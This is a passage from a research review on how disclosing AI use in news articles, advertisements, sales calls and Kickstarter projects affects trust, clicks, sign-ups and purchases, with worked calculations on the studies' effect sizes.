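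Visibility also complicates comparisons between long and short labels. In the first Trusting News experiment, people were more likely to notice longer labels. Added detail can therefore lower average trust by alerting more people to the AI use, even while it reassures those who read it. Researchers who measure only trust cannot tell whether a disclosure reassured readers or went unnoticed. They could find out by asking participants afterwards what AI had done. Altay and Gilardi asked a similar question, and participants' answers broadly matched the definitions they had read.

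### Disclosing AI use and being found out

A publisher that doesn't disclose its use of AI avoids an immediate loss of trust but risks a larger one. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it.

In two experiments presented at a conference in August 2025, disclosing AI use at the start did less harm to the source than revealing it later. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), with 997 participants, bylines that named AI from the start had no significant effect on credibility, whether they credited AI alone or AI and a human. Revealing concealed AI use later lowered the credibility of both the content and the source. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants, disclosure at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less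 of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Later revelation damaged trust in the source.

These results do not by themselves make disclosure the better choice for a publisher that cares only about its reputation, because that also depends on the chance of exposure. Concealment costs less trust on average when:

chance of exposure < loss of trust from disclosure / loss of trust from exposure

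Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in an outlet by 0.4 points, and being caught concealing it lowers trust by 1.2 points. The outlet then loses less trust on average by concealing its AI use as long as the chance of being caught is below one in three. Many publishers may be making a rough version of this calculation, given that only seven of the 200 AI-flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked disclosed any AI use.

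Concealing AI use becomes riskier as detection software improves, and one exposed article can make readers doubt everything else the outlet has published. Better disclosure wording can also weaken the case for concealment. If a short, accurate account of the journalist's role cut the loss from disclosure to 0.1 points, concealment would leave the outlet better off only if the chance of exposure were below about 8%.

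## What readers ask for and what they do: surveys and newspaper trials

In surveys, few people say they are comfortable with news made mostly by AI. This unease costs a publisher money only if it changes whether readers open an article, sign up for a newsletter or cancel a subscription. The few experiments that have recorded behaviour found small changes or none, and in one, subscribers were less likely to cancel after taking a quiz that slightly lowered their trust in the newspaper.

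### Comfort with AI in the newsroom

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with AI-made news that a human oversaw, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human. More than a third did not say they were comfortable even with entirely human-made news, so some of the unease is about news in general. The share who were comfortable was 19 points lower when the human had some help from AI.

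Comfort depends on the task. AI was acceptable to 55% for correcting spelling and grammar, 53% for translating and 41% for writing headlines. Only 26% were comfortable with AI creating a realistic image when no photograph existed, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. These figures had hardly changed since 2024, although weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18% to 34% of people. Wider use does not seem to have made people much keener on AI in the news. Australia may be a partial exception. UTS's *Putting the AI cart before the news horse* (2025) found that 21% of Australians were comfortable with mostly AI-made news, up from 17% a year earlier.

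People also expected AI to benefit publishers more than readers. Those who thought it would make news cheaper to produce outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 39 percentage points. More people also expected AI to make news less trustworthy than expected it to make news more trustworthy, by a margin of 19 points.

Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. This gap could explain why the fuller labels that Trusting News tested, some of which mentioned human review, mainly reassured readers who already trusted news. Other readers may not have believed the labels.

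The newest large survey, the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), covers 97,520 people in 48 markets, but its questions about AI are mostly about chatbots rather than AI-written articles. Ten per cent used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 20% trusted the answers. Trust in news overall fell to 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015.

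### What people want a disclosure to tell them

In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% of people wanted journalists to be open about their use of AI. About as many wanted to know how journalists would keep the work accurate and ethical, and 91.5% wanted to know whether and how a human had reviewed it. In the later survey on real disclosures, readers still asked for more detail than the newsrooms had given.

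For *Transparency is More Than a Label*, Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) ran three focus groups of seven people each in the Netherlands in summer 2024, asking what an AI disclosure should look like. Participants wanted to see the information without having to search for it. One suggested putting "AI-generated" at the start of the text, where a Dutch article might have a dateline such as "Amsterdam". Others wanted a logo in contrasting colours or a standard seal of approval.

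Participants also wanted disclosure to reflect how much AI was used. One proposed separate labels for articles that AI had fully generated, partly assisted with or only lightly touched. Another thought that polishing a text or checking sources might need no label. Readers in the Trusting News survey were stricter. More than half called disclosure "extremely important" for every listed use of AI except translation, for which 43% did.

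The focus groups thought disclosure mattered more for political news than for sport, and some participants were more willing to believe AI-made news from an established organisation. The groups also doubted that labels would work. One participant asked whether anybody would notice a fourth small icon beside three social media logos.

Twenty-one people are too few to represent a country, and the examples they saw probably shaped their answers. The researchers took the examples from websites that the ratings company NewsGuard had flagged as AI-generated news, including a false story that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought a yacht with American aid money. People who have just read that will want a conspicuous warning, but they might ask for a milder one from a newspaper that uses AI to shorten its own reporting.

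Most people have little experience of such labels. In the six-country survey, 77% used news daily, but only 19% recalled seeing an AI label daily. That share ranged from 6% in the UK to 33% in Japan. Most people thought they saw unlabelled AI content on news sites at least some of the time, though only about 15% said this happened often or always.

### Newsletter sign-ups after a real or AI-generated picture

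Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, measured behaviour as well as opinions by offering people something to sign up for. They showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. The text was the same for everyone, but the picture was either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched image made with DALL·E, each with or without a line stating its origin. The line for the AI image read "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)".

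Participants then chose whether to receive the site's free weekly newsletter. The researchers asked whether the picture was AI-generated only after this choice, and participants could not answer "unsure". The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from its regression coefficients.

| Picture | Said it was AI | Signed up | Signed up, among those who said AI | Signed up, among those who said real |
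|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Photograph, no credit** | 47.2% | 36.5% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| **Photograph, credited** | 42.9% | 39.3% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| **AI image, no label** | 45.8% | 37.0% | 31.4% | 41.8% |
| **AI image, labelled** | 51.6% | 37.2% | 33.4% | 41.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label changed sign-ups by a statistically significant amount. The label raised the share of people who said the image was AI by only 5.8 percentage points, and almost half of those who had seen the label still said the picture was real. They had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so haste doesn't explain their answers.

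People who believed the picture was made by AI signed up 6 to 10 points less often than people who did not, and it made little difference whether they were right.

The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not readers' beliefs about them, so the result doesn't establish that suspicion of AI drives away a tenth of an outlet's potential subscribers. Without a credit or label, people judged the photograph to be AI-generated about as often as the AI image (47.2% against 45.8%). Their answers therefore had almost nothing to do with which picture they saw, and probably depended a good deal on their own attitudes or mood. Someone who distrusts the media might both turn down the newsletter and suspect the photograph. So might someone bored by the article, since the question about the picture came after the newsletter offer.

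Adena and colleagues also report that the AI image raised demand by about ten points among people who misidentified the picture they saw. In this group, people shown the AI image thought it was real and people shown the photograph thought it was AI, so the difference reflects the same gap in belief rather than a benefit from undetected AI. Among people who thought they were looking at a real photograph, sign-ups were almost identical whether the picture was real (41.1%) or AI-generated (41.8%).

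To better isolate the effect of belief, the researchers used only the differences in belief that the randomly assigned labels had produced. In this analysis, believing the image was AI-generated lowered ratings of the outlet's quality, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them. The method works only if a label affects people solely by changing whether they think AI made the image, and at least one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

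If the belief really did lower demand by ten points, the label would still have had little effect on the average:

change in sign-ups ≈ 0.058 × 10 points ≈ 0.6 points

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5.5 points or more, so it rules out a collapse in demand after a label on one picture, but not a small loss. Signing up also required very little of participants. They did not pay for the newsletter or give an email address, and the researchers never sent it.

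### A quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

A German experiment followed readers for much longer. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected national newspaper in Munich. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz at the newspaper's invitation. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to identify which ones AI had made. The other half tried to name the countries where similar pictures had been taken. The AI quiz was far harder, with 28% of answers correct, compared with 88% in the country quiz.

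People who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news sources fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself fell less. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), who presented further results under the same title in July 2026, report that average trust in the newspaper was 2.91 out of 3 in the comparison group and that the AI quiz lowered it by 0.02 points.

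Over the first three days, these readers' daily visits to the newspaper nevertheless rose by 2.5% relative to the comparison group. The difference then shrank, and after the first five days it was no longer statistically significant. The increase came from people who already read a lot.

The more valuable result is that after five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher among those who had taken the AI quiz, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations. The researchers could link about 6,200 people to their subscriptions, so the difference is roughly 35 subscribers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so retention probably improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

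Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and compare sources. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper loses less reliability because it can filter some of them out. Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of what the newspaper publishes is wrong, compared with 20% of what circulates on social media. After the quiz, the reader raises these estimates to 7% and 35%. The reader now trusts the newspaper less, but its advantage over social media has grown from 15 percentage points to 28, so the subscription is worth more to the reader.

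This experiment tested awareness of fakes in general, not labels on the newspaper's own articles, so it does not prove that disclosure builds loyalty. Readers would learn from a label that the *Süddeutsche* itself used AI. Under the researchers' model, that could reduce their loyalty by making the newspaper look more like the sources it competes with.

The participants were also unusually loyal readers, and those who took the quiz chose to do so. A separate survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting effect on trust or on concern about misinformation.

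### The newspaper trial still under way

*AI in the Newsroom* (Brottrager, 2025) describes a plan for a registered trial with a regional newspaper, whose own readers will be randomly given articles written by journalists, by language models or by both together. All the articles draw on the same scientific sources. Some readers will see a human-written headline above an AI-written article, which should help the team separate what makes people click from what keeps them reading.

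The registry lists no results so far, and the trial is due to run until August 2027. With ten articles, the team expects to detect changes as small as 2–3% in reading time and about 10% in clicks. The public description does not mention a label. If readers aren't told who wrote each version, the trial will measure how well AI-written articles hold their attention, but it won't provide evidence about disclosure.

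### Why stated distrust and behaviour diverge

Part of the gap between what readers say in surveys and what they do comes from the survey questions. People asked about "news made mostly by AI" have to judge a whole category, and many will picture something worse than a translated article or an automated weather report. A reader who opens an article has a headline, a topic and a publisher to go on, and the label is a small item among them, if they see it at all. In the newsletter experiment, people most often gave curiosity or novelty as the reason for their choice (47%), while 1.8% mentioned trust or credibility.

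People also regularly use sources they do not trust. In the 2026 Digital News Report, 54% got news from social media and video networks, but trust in news on social media was only 22%. The Reuters Institute suggests that convenience outweighs concern. A reader deciding whether to keep a subscription similarly weighs trust against price, habit and the alternatives.

A third of the explanation may be arithmetic: small drops in trust should produce even smaller changes in behaviour, which most experiments cannot detect. The newsletter experiment has enough detail to try the sum. The labelled AI image lowered ratings of the outlet's quality by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with the credited photograph, close to the loss of trust that Toff and Simon found with an AI label on text. Among people who saw the uncredited photograph, those who thought it was AI rated the outlet about 0.74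 standard deviations lower than the rest and signed up 9.8 points less often. That is about 13 points for each standard deviation, so:

expected loss of sign-ups ≈ 0.15 × 13 ≈ 2 points

The actual difference between the two groups was 2.1 points (39.3% against 37.2%). The close match is partly luck, since chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The 13 points also depend on beliefs that were not randomly assigned. But the match shows that "labels lower trust" and "labels have no significant effect on behaviour" can both accurately describe the same small effect. An experiment would need about 9,000 people in each group to detect a two-point difference reliably.

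Stated intentions do not always follow trust, either. *AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a journal article with the same short title as the registered trial, concludes that AI in news production may lower trust in an outlet, but found no effect on willingness to pay. At the *Süddeutsche*, the AI quiz did not change how much people said they would pay, but it reduced cancellations. A publisher relying on the survey answers would have missed that reduction, which was the quiz's most profitable effect.

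The surveys still have some value. Some of the readers who think news organisations should never use AI may eventually act on that view. People can also want disclosure whether or not it changes what they read, just as someone might want to see a restaurant's hygiene rating and then eat there anyway.

### What nobody has measured

Almost all the studies measure readers' responses to a single encounter with a label. A subscriber to a newspaper that labels its AI-assisted articles might see hundreds of labels in a year, and the effect of that is hard to predict. Readers could stop noticing the labels, as they stop noticing bylines. They could learn from experience that the labelled articles are reliable. Or the labels could gradually weaken their sense that journalists make the paper, and they might then cancel when the price rises.

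The familiar outlet matters as much as the repetition. When Trusting News used real stories from named outlets, AI-assisted translation made almost no difference to trust, and the average drop in trust for AI-assisted summaries was not statistically significant. These results are mildly encouraging for established publishers, but translation and summaries were among the least controversial uses of AI. The disclosures also linked to each outlet's AI policy, and the participants were not necessarily regular readers.

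Averages could also hide differences between groups of readers. In the newsroom survey, 31% of respondents under 35 said a disclosure made them much less likely to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. Yet people who often used AI reacted more favourably, and younger people use it more. Nobody has tested whether younger readers or frequent AI users go on to read less after seeing a disclosure.

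A newspaper could find out by randomly assigning subscribers, rather than articles, to different disclosures and keeping each person in the same group for several months. Where the law or the paper's own policy requires a label, it could still compare a bare "AI-generated" label with a sentence describing what the journalist did. If 4% of subscribers normally cancel within five months, roughly the rate in the *Süddeutsche* comparison group, detecting a rise to 5% would take about 6,700 subscribers in each group. A large newspaper could run such a test, since the *Süddeutsche* had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Many of the small local papers where Russell and colleagues found the most AI use could not run one alone.

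## Advertising and sales: what disclosure does to clicks and purchases

Advertising platforms record how often people see and click on an advertisement, so advertisers can measure behaviour on a scale that few newspapers can match. The largest reported effects of AI disclosure, including a 31.5% fall in clicks and a fall of about 80% in purchases, come from advertising and sales. By comparison, labels in most news experiments lowered ratings by 2.5% to 5% of the rating scale.

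### "Sponsored" labels on news sites

News sites used a similar disclosure long before AI labels. Many publish articles that advertisers have paid for and that look like the site's own journalism, a practice known as native advertising. Often only a small tag such as "sponsored" distinguishes these articles.

Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two experiments that varied the wording and position of the tag disclosing that an article was advertising. More people recognised the article as advertising when the tag was in the middle or at the bottom of the page, and when it used the word "advertising" or "sponsored". Position mattered because it affected whether people looked at the tag. Those who recognised the advertising generally gave more negative evaluations.

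Most readers do not recognise sponsored articles as advertising. Michelle Amazeen, writing for the watchdog Truth in Advertising, describes an experiment with Wojdynski in which 800 Americans saw a sponsored article with a disclosure and fewer than 10% realised it was commercial. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that more people recognised the advertising when the disclosure used explicit language in a prominent format. It adds that most sites put the tag at the top of the page, where people are less likely to notice it than in the middle. Readers who notice the tag may still not understand it. In a review of earlier research, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) point out that many people do not know "sponsored" means paid advertising.

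These results affect how to read any average:

average loss ≈ share who recognise the disclosure × loss among those who do

If 10% of readers recognise a sponsored article as advertising and each rates the publisher one point lower, the average rating falls by 0.1 points. If a clearer label raises recognition to 40%, the average falls by 0.4 points, even though no individual reacts more strongly. A publisher that tracks only the average could conclude that a small, vague label is harmless when most readers have missed it. This calculation is simplified, because people who notice the label may have been more suspicious to begin with.

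Sponsored articles can also damage the outlet that carries them. *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, by Amazeen and Muddiman, reports an experiment in which attitudes towards the publisher and its perceived credibility declined for both established and online-only news outlets. Attitudes fell further for the online-only outlets, and the researchers suggest that established publishers may benefit from their reputations. AI labels could have the same effects, though a "sponsored" tag reveals something worse, because it tells readers that somebody paid to influence them. An AI label describes how an article was made and implies no motive to mislead.

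### Chatbots that made sales calls

The fall of about 80% comes from an experiment that predates today's language models. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). They randomly assigned each customer to a human caller or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by more than 79.7% when customers learned at the start that they were talking to a chatbot.

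Based on these figures, the undisclosed chatbot made about four sales for every one made by an inexperienced worker, while the disclosed chatbot made about 0.8. Disclosure therefore lowered the chatbot's performance from the level of the company's proficient workers to slightly below that of its inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to a subjective perception of machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. But "competent" here means good at selling. Someone who turns down a financial product on learning that the caller is a machine has not necessarily made a mistake, and sales figures don't measure whether buyers were better off. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict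 sense than it first appears.

The effect was smaller among customers who had experience with AI and when the disclosure came later. Later disclosure may protect sales because customers have less chance to act on it.

More recent results for voice systems are mixed. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) cites one study in which people were less likely to respond to a voice chatbot that identified itself as AI, and another in which a cloned voice increased trust even after disclosure. The 80% figure shows how much disclosure could matter in one company's phone calls in the late 2010s, but it is a poor guide to how customers would react now.

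### Advertisements that look AI-generated

Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied what happens when nobody discloses AI use but viewers may suspect it. They used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on sites such as MSN and NBC News. In July 2023 Taboola gave all its English-language advertisers a free tool that generated images with Stable Diffusion 2, an early image model.

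The researchers compared AI advertisements with human-made ones that the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. Comparing all AI advertisements with all human-made ones would be misleading, because different advertisers use AI for different products. The 1,186 matched sets contained 4,633 advertisements, and the researchers stopped counting clicks in each set as soon as one of its advertisements ended.

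Within this sample, the raw click-through rate was 0.76% for AI images (885,434 clicks from about 117 million views) and 0.65% for human-made ones (about 1.64 million clicks from 253 million views). That is an advantage of about 17% for AI, and with so many views it can't be luck. But it disappeared when the researchers compared advertisements only with others in the same set. With controls for features such as price and wording, the coefficient for AI images was −0.0397, with a standard error of 0.0490. For rates this low, converting it gives the approximate change in clicks:

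e^(−0.0397) ≈ 0.96, or 4% fewer clicks

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% fewer clicks to 6% more. Much of the raw advantage therefore probably came from AI images appearing more often in campaigns that attracted many clicks anyway.

The researchers then asked five online workers to judge whether each image looked human-made or AI-generated. The workers were poor at telling. They thought a quarter of the human-made images were likely or definitely AI-generated, and recognised only 41% of the AI images. The raw click-through rates nevertheless differed according to how the images looked:

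| | Did not look like AI | Looked like AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| **AI-generated image** | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| **Human-made image** | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The matched analysis supports the main pattern. Among images that looked definitely human-made, AI-generated ones got about 33% more clicks than ones made by people. This advantage shrank as the AI images looked more artificial, and disappeared slightly past the middle of the scale.

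Exner and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for images that people suspect are AI-generated. That is plausible, and people in the newsletter experiment also signed up less often when they thought a picture was AI-generated. But suspicion may not be the whole explanation. If it were, human-made images that people mistook for AI should lose about as many clicks as AI images they correctly identified. In the full analysis, the loss for human-made images was much smaller and could be due to chance. Images that look like AI may also have garish colours or garbled lettering, which can put people off whatever they think of AI. The researchers controlled for many such features but could not randomly assign how artificial an image looked.

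Image generators have since improved. When the team recreated some of the images with Stable Diffusion 3, a model from 2024, people found them less artificial on average, though some still looked much more artificial than others. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that a carefully designed AI system outperformed human designers. As AI-made ads become harder to spot by their appearance, labels will matter more to what viewers believe.

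### The 31.5% fall in clicks

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose directly tested the effect of AI labels. According to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), advertisements created entirely by AI increased click-through rates by up to 19%, while disclosing AI involvement reduced effectiveness by up to 31.5%. Using AI to modify a human design brought no significant improvement.

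*AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by the marketing software company Dataïads, describes the field test in detail. The team ran ten versions of advertisements for cosmetics and beauty brands through Google and recorded 4,026 clicks from 105,999 views.

| Advertisement | Click-through rate | Compared with human-made |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Human-made, no label** | 3.73% | – |
| **AI-created, no label** | 4.44% | 19% higher |
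| **AI disclosed** | 2.56% | 31% lower |

NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes the fall as the result of telling consumers that an advertisement was made with AI. That suggests a comparison between the same advertisement with and without a label. As The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* makes clear, the comparison was with unlabelled human-made advertisements. Compared with unlabelled AI-created advertisements, the fall is larger:

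1 − (2.56 / 4.44) ≈ 42%

However, the labels also appeared on advertisements that AI had only modified, and those did no better than human-made ones without a label. The effect of the label itself is therefore probably between 31% and 42%.

The uncertainty depends on how many people saw each version. If the ten versions had equal shares, each had about 10,600 views. That gives about 395 clicks for the human-made version and 271 for a labelled one. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is then:

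√(1/395 + 1/271) ≈ 0.079

This gives a 95% confidence interval of a 20% to 41% fall. The same calculation for the 19% gain gives 4% to 36%. Labels very probably reduced clicks in this test, but 31.5% is much too precise. The interval for the fall would be somewhat narrower if the team pooled several labelled versions, and wider if the same people saw an advertisement repeatedly, because their decisions would not be independent.

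An advertising platform also controls who sees each advertisement. Exner and colleagues note that such tests measure the combined effect of the advertisement and the platform's targeting. If Google's software began showing a labelled version to different people, some of the fall would be due to the change in audience.

A label's effect also depends on the product. People look at a beauty advertisement partly to judge what a shampoo does for hair or a cream does for skin, so a label saying that AI made the picture gives them a good reason to discount it. They might care less about an AI-generated background in an advertisement for accounting software.

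Even so, the IAB, an advertising trade body, already uses the number to argue against labelling every advertisement made with AI, according to *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of the loss may also come from distraction. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), labels attracted viewers' gaze early and drew attention away from the persuasive parts of the advertisement. Labels hurt attitudes more when their wording suggested more automation, so distraction does not explain the whole loss. A field test could separate distraction from the effect of what the label says by giving the human-made version a label of the same size, such as "Photographed in a studio".

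### Perceived effort

People may click less on ads that disclose AI use because they think the advertiser made little effort. Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice tested this idea in eight studies, using experiments and data from Meta. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, people who saw a disclosure tended to think the ad had taken little effort and assumed that the product was poor too. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points when ads carried a disclosure.

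How much that fall of 2.23 percentage points matters depends on the starting click rate. From 10%, it would mean losing 22% of clicks, and from Lee and colleagues' 3.73%, 60%. The average rate on Taboola was below 1%, so it could not fall that far. The 2.23 points therefore cannot be compared directly with the 31.5%, which is a proportion of the starting rate.

The pattern across products supports the explanation better than the size of the fall does. Disclosure harmed advertisements more when they were for handmade goods, where buyers pay for somebody's work, and less when they emphasised the efficiency of machines. A general dislike of AI would not obviously produce that difference.

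Buyers may be reasoning sensibly, because a potter who won't photograph the pots may have skimped on other things too, and a shopper can't inspect the glaze online. The inference is much weaker for a small firm that makes good products but can't afford a photographer.

The evidence from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects that do not exist yet, involves larger decisions than a click. In August 2023 it began requiring creators to explain how they used AI. Wang and Liang compared projects that used AI with other projects, before and after the change. They estimate that the policy reduced the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. If both estimates are right, the remaining backers also pledged about a fifth less each:

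(1 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.239) ≈ 0.79

This method counts any change after August 2023 that affected AI projects but not the others as an effect of the policy. If a wave of poor AI projects arrived in the same months, or backers grew tired of AI, the estimate would be too large. The researchers identified AI projects by searching for keywords, even among projects that predated the policy, so many of those earlier projects had presumably mentioned AI already. The policy may therefore have made known AI use more prominent and specific more often than it revealed AI use for the first time.

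To find out why disclosure did harm, Wang and Liang ran four online experiments with edited versions of real Kickstarter disclosures. More AI involvement made people think the creator was less competent. Specific disclosures made the creator seem more competent and reduced suspicion that the creator was misrepresenting how they used AI. Very enthusiastic disclosures increased that suspicion and made people less willing to pledge. Newspapers should probably avoid describing their AI tools as an exciting innovation.

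A disclosure of AI use can affect how people judge both a creator's effort and their competence. A backer might think an illustrator who used AI was lazy, or couldn't draw. Evidence of effort would address only the first doubt. A specific account of what the illustrator did and what AI did could address both, which may be why it helped on Kickstarter.

*More Than Saying “It's AI”* (2026) found a similar benefit in advertising. When people thought a disclosure was transparent about AI's role, they found the creative process more credible and liked the advertisement more. The benefit was greater when the advertiser seemed to disclose under outside pressure rather than voluntarily, and when the disclosure signalled compliance with regulation. By contrast, Schilke and Reimann found that workers who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A regulatory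 signal may therefore make a good explanation more effective without removing the penalty for using AI.

Social media users also respond to the human role. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 people saw identical posts with different labels. Emotional engagement was lower with either AI label than with a human label, by the following amounts:

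| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Emotional** | about 24 points | about 46 points |
| **Informative** | about 13 points | about 27 points |

The losses for informative posts were a little over half those for emotional ones, and the label "AI-enhanced" led to about half the loss that "AI-generated" did. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, argues that people expect a real person behind an emotional post. This is close to the effort explanation but differs from it, because a travel influencer could spend hours perfecting an AI-generated sunset without having been there.

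### When labels made no measurable difference

The advertising research company MediaScience found no harm from labels in video advertisements. It divided 900 Americans into five groups, one of which saw no label. Marketing Dive gives the scores:

| Label | Realised AI made it | Liked the advertisement | Positive about the brand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **None** | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| **Icon throughout** | 38% | 56% | 44% |
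| **Text, seconds 4 to 6** | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| **Text, first 3 seconds** | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| **Text throughout** | 49% | 69% | 49% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had 180 people, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points between two of them. No labelled group differed from the unlabelled group by that much in liking or brand attitude. The study therefore gives no good evidence that people like an advertisement more with a text label than with no label, or less with an icon. It could also have missed a real fall of several points. The gap between the icon and the text labels is harder to explain by chance, since 56% of the icon group liked the advertisement, compared with 69% or 70% of the text groups.

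The study's findings are limited because even the most effective label raised the share of people who realised that AI had made the advertisement by only 13 percentage points. About half the people who saw text throughout the advertisement still did not realise it. If all the people the label made aware had gone from liking the advertisement to not liking it, the share who liked it would have fallen by 13 points, and a less extreme reaction would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

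MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video platform, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring advertisers. The study measured opinions and memory, not clicks or purchases. MediaScience's founder, Duane Varan, adds the condition that "the ad is good". This condition is reasonable, since a label on a bad advertisement may confirm what viewers already suspected.

Participants preferred the icon to every other form of disclosure, although it barely raised awareness. People who have just learned what an icon means may overestimate how well it would inform others.

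Outside experiments, many people will never see a disclosure. Google puts the information in a panel that viewers open from a menu or an icon on the advertisement. According to Wessel, Meta's figures show that about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Often there is no label at all. In a check by Resemble AI, a detection company, only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use (Rijo, 2026). While labels remain this rare, experiments measure how people react to something unusual, and the reaction could weaken if labels became common.

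### What carries over to news

People expect advertisers to try to persuade them and rarely rely on them to check claims impartially. They usually decide within a moment whether to click on an advertisement. News readers depend on the outlet to check its stories, and may have read that outlet for years. An AI label mainly affects an advertisement's appeal, but on a news article it also raises the question of whether anyone checked the story.

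This difference could make the penalty larger for news, because the label concerns something readers rely on and so have more reason to care about. It could also make the penalty smaller, because readers can judge the article itself and the outlet's reputation, while someone glancing at a banner ad may see little except a picture, a slogan and the label.

The size of the fall in clicks does not carry over directly, because clicks and ratings are different measures. Suppose that people's interest in an advertisement follows a bell curve, and that only those above a certain point click. A click-through rate of 3.73% puts that point 1.78 standard deviations above the average, and a rate of 2.56% puts it 1.95 above. The label then has the same effect as lowering everyone's interest by:

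1.95 − 1.78 = 0.17 standard deviations

That is about the same as the effect on trust in Toff and Simon's news experiment (d between 0.17 and 0.19). The close match is partly luck. The interval for the fall in clicks, 20% to 41%, corresponds to a shift of between 0.10 and 0.23, and comparing labelled advertisements with unlabelled AI-created ones gives about 0.25. The calculation also assumes the bell curve is accurate at its far end, which nobody has checked. But it shows how a 31% fall in clicks and a small drop in trust could come from equally mild reactions.

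This is because clicking on an advertisement is rare. The few people who click are mostly only just interested enough to do so, so a slight loss of interest stops many of them. If half of all viewers normally clicked, the same shift of 0.17 would reduce the share from 50% to about 43%, a fall of 13%. The 31% fall in advertising clicks therefore doesn't imply that a newspaper would lose 31% of its readers. It might still see large percentage changes in rare actions, such as clicking on one story among dozens on a homepage.

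Findings about whether people notice disclosures carry over better to news, because they concern how people look at a page. The research on sponsored articles used news sites, and it suggests that a publisher should test whether readers saw and understood an AI label before concluding that those readers do not mind AI. Trusting News found that most people noticed a disclosure at the bottom of an article, but fewer than half noticed one they had to hover over to reveal.

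People also prefer a visible human role in advertising, on Kickstarter and on social media, as they do in the news experiments on wording. A photographer's long day in the studio may make an advertisement more appealing without making its claims any truer. In journalism, though, effort often goes into finding documents, calling people back and checking what they said, which makes errors less likely. A news disclosure such as "our reporter attended the hearing and checked the quotes" therefore gives readers evidence about accuracy as well as effort, if it is true.

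The phone-sales result applies least to news. Customers were talking to a caller who was trying to sell them something, and they could hang up as soon as they heard the disclosure. A closer parallel in news would be a subscriber who calls to cancel and reaches a chatbot designed to change their mind.

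## Whether labels protect readers from false or persuasive content

Lawmakers who require AI labels usually want to do more than inform people. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that the EU's labelling rules are partly meant to limit disinformation and its effects on elections. A label can lower readers' trust without achieving these aims. It protects readers from falsehoods only if it reduces their belief in false content more than in true content, and from propaganda only if it makes the propaganda less persuasive.

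### Persuasion by labelled messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, showed them a message arguing for it, and asked again. Few people hold firm views on the four policies used, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, so the messages had a good chance of changing their minds. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the message labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or with no author mentioned.

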